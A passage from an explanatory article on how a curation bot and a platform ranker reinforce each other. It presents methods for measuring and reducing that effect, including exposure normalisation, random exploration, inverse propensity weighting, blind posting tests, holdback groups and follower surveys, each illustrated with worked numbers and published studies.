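If the ranker gave each image 1,000 views regardless of what the bot did, the bot would post 30 fog images a day. When the ranker and the bot respond to each other, they settle at 60 images a day with 4,000 views each. Likes per image rise from 40 to 160, even though followers enjoy fog no more than before.

The strength of the loop is the product of the two responses, 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the bot added 20 images instead of 10 for every 40 likes, the product would be 1, and both numbers would keep growing until something else stopped them, such as the ranker's limit on posts by one author. Neither operator could predict this from their own code, because each controls only one of the two responses.

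A bot that used like rates would avoid this loop, since the rate stays at 4%. Like rates would still be misleading in the car and mountain example, where the ranker changes who sees each picture.

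## Measuring and reducing the system's influence on its own data

Like rates correct for how many people see a post, but not for which people the ranker shows it to, keywords the bot no longer posts, or likes that followers give because of the bot's name. Each problem needs a different remedy, and only the social network can carry out some of the remedies.

### Scoring a post against the account's recent posts

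Normalising a result means expressing it relative to what is usual for the account. In the simplest version, the bot divides a post's likes by the median for the account's last 50 posts. This needs no exposure figures, and it stops a growing audience from pushing every post past a fixed threshold. But a post that the ranker happened to show to twice as many people will still score about twice as high.

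A better version compares posts at equal exposure. The bot checks each post's likes when it reaches 1,000 views and calculates

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where rᵢ is the post's like rate at that point, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same rate for the last 50 posts. In an earlier example, an image that 8% of regular viewers liked scored below one that 5% liked, because strangers had also seen it. If the ranker shows posts to regulars first, the first 1,000 views give 80 likes and 50, which is the right order. If it picks even the first viewers by their interests, as it did for the racing car, the comparison is still wrong.

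Subtracting the mean also removes likes that every post gets. If two posts get 580 and 520 likes, including 500 each from loyal followers, subtracting their mean of 550 gives 30 and −30. Dividing by the mean gives 1.05 and 0.95, which makes the posts look almost the same. Neither method removes the random variation in loyal followers' likes from post to post.

Normalised scores can hide a decline, because the average recent post always scores about zero. If the account's like rate falls from 6% to 3% over a year, the scores will look the same. The operator therefore also needs the original rates and, ideally, a set of reference images to post a few at a time throughout the year.

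### Reserving some posts for random choice

The bot has to post some images that its rule would have rejected, because adjusting the scores can't supply results for images it never posted. It might reserve 10% of its posts for keywords drawn at random and choose the rest as usual. It should also log the probability with which it chose each post's keyword, since the rule changes whenever new likes come in and the operator may not be able to work out the probability later.

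In their survey of recommender systems, Chen and colleagues list collecting random data as one of the main ways to stop a feedback loop from amplifying biases. Netflix collects such data when choosing artwork for a film or series. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) report in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* that the company serves randomly chosen images to a small share of its traffic and records the exact probability of each choice. They consider these exact probabilities the most important factor in making results from stored data agree with later live tests.

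The number of posts the bot needs depends on how small a difference it should detect. For two keywords, the usual approximation is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

posts per keyword, where δ is the difference in average likes and σ is the standard deviation between posts. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that the test will find a difference between two equally good keywords 5% of the time. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. To detect a difference of 10 likes with a standard deviation of 20, the bot needs about 63 posts per keyword.

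A bot that makes 130 posts a day, 13 of them random, would need about ten days to compare two keywords and 14 weeks to compare 20. With 20 equally good keywords there are 190 pairs, so about ten pairs would appear to differ by chance. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many posts. If 60% of viewers react only to the bot's name, a difference of 10 likes shrinks to 4, and the bot needs about 390 posts per keyword. It would need even more if a few posts get most of the likes, as on Reddit.

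Picking some posts at random often lowers average likes only modestly. If chosen posts average 60 likes and random ones 50, picking 10% of posts at random lowers the overall average from 60 to 59.

Some tests work better when keywords have unequal chances of being chosen. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) examines a system that would choose only among the ten most rewarding options. Estimates of the system's performance from uniformly random data were often far too high or too low. If a bot has 1,000 keywords and the operator wants to test a rule that would use only ten, just 1% of uniformly random posts will be relevant. Giving those ten a higher probability is better, as long as the others keep some chance.

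Random selection covers only the images that the bot's search finds, and the ranker may show unusual posts to fewer people. Random selection can also influence followers. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a little exploration made interests narrow faster.

### Weighting results by the probability of selection

Even with some random posts, a bot will have far more results for its favourite keywords than for the rest. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each result by its propensity, the probability that the system would select that option. For N posts, the estimate for keyword a is

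$$\hat V(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\frac{y_i}{p_i(a)}$$

where aᵢ is the keyword of post i, yᵢ is its number of likes and pᵢ(a) is the probability that the bot would choose a for that post.

To see why this works, suppose keyword a would earn yᵢ(a) likes in a particular slot. With probability pᵢ(a), the bot chooses it and the sum gains yᵢ(a)/pᵢ(a). Otherwise the sum gains nothing. The expected gain is therefore

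$$p_i(a)\times\frac{y_i(a)}{p_i(a)} = y_i(a)$$

and the estimate is correct on average.

Suppose a bot makes 1,000 posts and chooses keyword A with probability 0.9 and keyword B with probability 0.1. A gets 900 posts and earns 45,000 likes, while B gets 100 posts and earns 6,000. The totals favour A, but the weighted estimates are

$$\frac{45{,}000}{0.9 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{6{,}000}{0.1 \times 1{,}000} = 60$$

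likes per post, so B is better.

Ordinary averages would give the same answer here because the probabilities never change, but they can be misleading when the probabilities vary. In the next example, posts earn twice as many likes in the evening, and the bot chooses A with probability 0.8 during the day and 0.2 in the evening.

| Time | Posts for A | Likes per post for A | Posts for B | Likes per post for B |
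|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 400 | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| Evening | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80 |

A does better at both times, but its overall average is 60 and B's is 72, because most of B's posts went out in the evening. Weighting raises A's average to (20,000/0.8 + 10,000/0.2)/1,000 = 75 and lowers B's to (4,000/0.2 + 32,000/0.8)/1,000 = 60. These are the averages each keyword would have had if the bot had used it for all 1,000 posts.

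Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) tested the method on film ratings in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They filled in a complete table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, then revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to be visible. They also made two deliberately flawed sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some films that users would give one star, and the second did so for some films that users would give four. The average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Estimates from the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

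The method also improved predictions on real data. In one test, Schnabel and colleagues used ratings of songs that people had chosen themselves to predict ratings of randomly chosen songs. Weighting reduced the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller set of coat ratings, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The song comparison isn't entirely even, because the weighted method used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities, while the unweighted method used none. Still, the result suggests that even a small random sample can be valuable.

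### What weighting costs

The estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off when a propensity is small. In the example with keywords A and B, suppose chance gives B 110 posts instead of 100, and each still earns 60 likes. B's estimate rises to 66 although B is no better. If likes have a standard deviation of 20 between posts, the standard error of B's estimate is about 6, and the difference of 10 likes between the keywords is only about 1.5 times its standard error. If B's propensity were 0.01, the standard error of its estimate would rise to about 20.

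A self-normalised version avoids much of this noise by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of posts:

$$\hat V_{SN}(a) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} y_i/p_i(a)}{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} 1/p_i(a)}$$

With 110 posts for B, this still gives 60. The standard error for B falls from 6 to 2, and the difference between the keywords is now nearly five times its standard error. In general the method introduces a slight bias, but the smaller standard error usually justifies it.

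*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou et al., 2012) also discards results whose weight exceeds a limit and calculates how much error this could cause. If the possible error is large, the system needs to explore more widely. If the remaining uncertainty comes from too few results, it needs to collect more data in the same way.

They tried this on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, by randomising the minimum score an advertisement needed for a prominent place on the page. For five weeks, the engine multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. They used the resulting 22 million pages to estimate what would happen if the minimum were about 18% lower. Results from a separate group of pages with that lower minimum closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no detectable effect on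 clicks or revenue.

Weighting fails if the bot always posts its highest-scoring candidate, because every other candidate then has zero probability of being posted. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that methods that rely on random selection are severely biased when applied to data from systems that don't select randomly.

In large systems, the probabilities may also be unavailable because several programs each make part of the selection. In *Beyond IPS* (2026), Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta instead predict people's reactions with a model, which they train with more weight on advertisements that the systems being compared would show. On real traffic, this method picked the best system most often when they combined it with a further correction. A curation bot has a similar problem, because it can log the probability of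 posting an image but not the probability that the ranker will show it to a given follower.

Weighting cannot remove the source effect either. If 40 likes on every post came from followers who like whatever the bot posts, the estimates for A and B would still be 50 and 60, though only 10 and 20 of those likes were due to the pictures.

A weighted estimate also cannot predict how tastes will change. Bottou and colleagues state that their estimates leave out users' and advertisers' later reactions. In the first example of spheres and fog, the like rate for spheres was 5.5% when they filled 10% of the feed, and it fell as followers saw more of them. A weighted estimate from that period would predict 5.5% for a feed of nothing but spheres, but the actual rate would be 1%. For this reason, Bottou and colleagues recommend also tracking measures of satisfaction, such as human ratings of the advertisements'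 relevance.

### What new data did on a short-video platform

A campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms may have accidentally corrected a recommender system's picture of its users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang describe how the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the ranker raised these videos' scores for a random 10% of users until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the remaining 90%.

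About 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group received a reminder. During the campaign, the treatment group as a whole used the app 14.75% more at night than the control group and 2.18% more overall. Its night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, while the difference in overall use was no longer detectable after the sixth week.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to missing results. If a system underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them celebrity videos, so it gets little evidence of its mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system's recommendations were different even after the boost ended.

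The main evidence comes from 38 categories of video. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment gained a larger share of recommendations. Over the following eight weeks, for example, games' share rose by 3.9% relative to its previous level, while cars' share fell by 1.8%.

To separate changes in the system from changes in taste, the researchers divided the number of videos played in each category by the number recommended, which is another form of normalising by exposure. People became more likely to play recommended videos in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. If the reminders had worked mainly as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been mostly in celebrity-related categories.

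The explanation fits these figures, but the experiment doesn't prove it because nobody observed the system's estimates of users' interests directly. After the campaign, celebrity videos rose only from 2.03% to about 2.04% of recommendations, a surprisingly small change if the system had discovered a hidden interest in them. The shift towards games might partly reflect what people watch late at night. The researchers also expected the largest changes for users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The averages fit this prediction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

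Whatever the mechanism, the campaign led people to stay up later, the opposite of its aim. Random selection does not help when the problem is the choice of metric, because a system that optimises viewing can use the better data to keep people watching longer.

### Posting the same images from an unknown account

Blind posting tests check for the source effect. The operator publishes the same images in random order from the bot's account and from an unknown one, then compares how the two audiences rank them.

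Similar rankings would show that likes on the bot's account still distinguish better posts from worse ones, but would not rule out an influence from the bot's name, since likes given out of loyalty may raise every post equally. The operator can learn more by comparing how much better chosen images do than random ones on each account. Suppose 75 images that the bot chose and 75 random candidates appear on both accounts. On the unknown account, 6% of viewers like the chosen images and 4% like the random ones, a gap of 2 points. On the bot's account, the figures are 5.4% and 4.6%, a gap of 0.8 points. If the two audiences are otherwise alike, this 60% reduction in the gap suggests that about 60% of the bot's viewers react only to its name.

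This many images would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the shrinkage if the unknown account had 100 viewers per post, the shared random shock were one percentage point, and images of each kind were about equally good. With 100 viewers, the discrimination formula gives only about 0.72 for qualities of 6% and 4%, so the two accounts would often rank a pair of images differently by chance.

The harder problem is that the audiences differ. People who follow an abstract art bot may be better than strangers at telling a striking image from a dull one, which would widen the gap between the two on the bot's account and hide some of the source effect. Or they may have seen so many similar images that only unusual ones still impress them. The operator could instead invite a random sample of followers to rate images without seeing the bot's name. However, those who accept may be the most loyal,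 and some may recognise the bot's style.

A social network can avoid this problem by hiding the name from a random share of each post's viewers, as Taylor and colleagues did. At the 5% rate Taylor gives for that experiment, a post with 20,000 viewers would get judgements from 1,000 people who could not see its source, and the network could rank posts using those judgements. Chand and colleagues write in their summary that the experiment's results suggest anonymous voting could improve content on social platforms.

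An unknown account also has lower visible like counts, so blind posting mixes the effect of the source with the effect of the count. Glenski and colleagues added early votes at random to study their influence, but most operators could not do this without faking likes. If the network allows an account to hide its like counts, the bot could hide them on a random half of its posts. The operator will need to replace the unknown account from time to time, because it may build up its own reputation.

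### Keeping some users on a frozen system

None of these tests measures what months of selection have done to the followers. A service can measure that with a holdback group, a random set of users who keep an older or simpler system while everyone else gets the current one. The Netflix experiment, in which one group kept the same recommender system for 60 days, was a short holdback.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) describes an experiment that had been running since June 2016. Twitter randomly assigned 1% of accounts to a control group and 4% to a treatment group with algorithmic recommendations. New accounts could enter the experiment at creation, and each account stayed in its group permanently. People in the treatment group could temporarily switch off the recommendations, but the analysis still counted them as treated. Excluding them would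 have broken the randomisation, since people who switch them off may differ from those who don't.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that about two million users in this experiment had a chronological feed. It also reports that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that the algorithm amplified extreme groups.

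Long experiments matter most when a change affects the quality of content. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts did not think that changes commonly help in the short term and harm in the long term, or the reverse. In a review of 200 Netflix tests, for example, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same decision in 95% of cases.

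But quality was one of the exceptions. Facebook removed some of the quality measures from its ranking, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month the group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but exceeded the holdback group's after three months. These are companies' accounts of their own tests, and participants thought reversals were overrepresented in published work because they make more interesting stories. Even so, a bot that tested a stricter quality rule for a week could easily reject it too soon.

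Participants also said that a ranking change can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on a social network's number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test captures only about 15% of it.

A holdback group is never completely isolated. Its members see posts by creators who have adapted to the current system, and recommender systems often learn from all users together. In the sleep experiment, what the system learned from the treatment group could have changed recommendations for the control group, which would have made the measured effect too small. A holdback group also measures only a system's total effect, so it cannot show how much of that effect comes from changed tastes and how much from better or worse selection.

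A curation bot with one public stream cannot have a holdback group, because every follower receives the same posts. The operator could run a second account with a frozen selection rule, but people choose which accounts to follow, so the two audiences would soon differ. Switching between the old and new rules in randomly chosen weeks would measure immediate reactions but not a gradual change in taste, because the same followers would experience both rules. Only an operator with dozens of similar accounts could assign the rules to accounts at random.

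### Surveys, saves and later return

If likes measure the wrong thing, the bot needs another signal. The most direct way to get one is to ask people what they want to see, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets. In the example of the car crash and the drawing of a bridge, the operator could show both pictures to a random sample of followers, without the name or like counts, and ask which they would rather have in their feed. If 60% of all followers prefer the drawing, about 190 answers would give an 80% chance of showing that most of them do.

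Surveying followers about every post would be impractical when there are more than a hundred a day. The operator could instead survey them about a few hundred posts and work out which combination of likes, shares and other reactions best predicts their answers. The bot could then score its other posts with that combination. The operator would have to repeat the survey regularly, because once the bot optimises this score, it will favour posts for which the prediction is too high. Surveys also miss people who don't answer.

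Saving a post may be closer to what Pak wanted from Archillect, since people who use images for inspiration have a reason to keep them. If saves are private, people cannot use them to show support for an account, and there is no public count to influence them. But a trusted name can still make an image seem worth saving, and not every network shows accounts how often people save their posts.

A recommender system can also measure whether people come back. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a live test on an app that ranked items by predicted "stickiness", a long-term reward, instead of counting only whether people discovered them. Both versions tested used this reward, but one updated its predictions as partial results came in, so it learned about new items sooner.

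A follower's later return is hard to link to a single post by a curation bot, because a follower who comes back on Friday may have seen dozens of the bot's images since Monday. Return is therefore more useful for comparing whole weeks of posts than for choosing individual images. It can also be a poor proxy, because people may return out of habit to a feed they wish they used less.

### Matching symptoms to tests and remedies

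Several faults can produce the same symptom, so the tests in this table help the operator narrow down the cause before changing the selection rule.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every post passes the threshold | The audience has grown | Compare like rates at equal exposure | Score posts against the account's recent posts |
| Good and bad posts get similar like rates | Source effect, or posts that are close in quality | Post chosen and random images from the bot's account and an unknown one | Average over more posts, and use ratings from people who cannot see the name |
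| The same image does well one day and badly the next | Timing, luck or the count effect | Post copies at random hours, and hide counts on a random half if possible | Judge keywords over many posts |
| A keyword disappears after a few weak results | Lock-in by selection | Try it again in randomly chosen slots, with enough posts to detect the difference | Keep a permanent share of random posts |
| A keyword leads in total likes but not in likes per post | The bot posts it more often | Compare weighted estimates | Log selection probabilities and stop ranking by totals |
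| Likes rise as the content moves away from its starting point | Drift in selection or tastes, or a change of audience | Post matched sets of images months apart and compare reactions from the same followers | Limit how far new keywords may move from the original ones |
| Likes rise but followers say they are less satisfied | A poor proxy | Survey a random sample of followers | Choose posts by a score that predicts survey answers, and check it regularly |
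| Likes per post rise but the like rate does not | The ranker is giving posts more exposure | Compare likes at the same number of views | Use like rates, and check whether the ranker is choosing different viewers |
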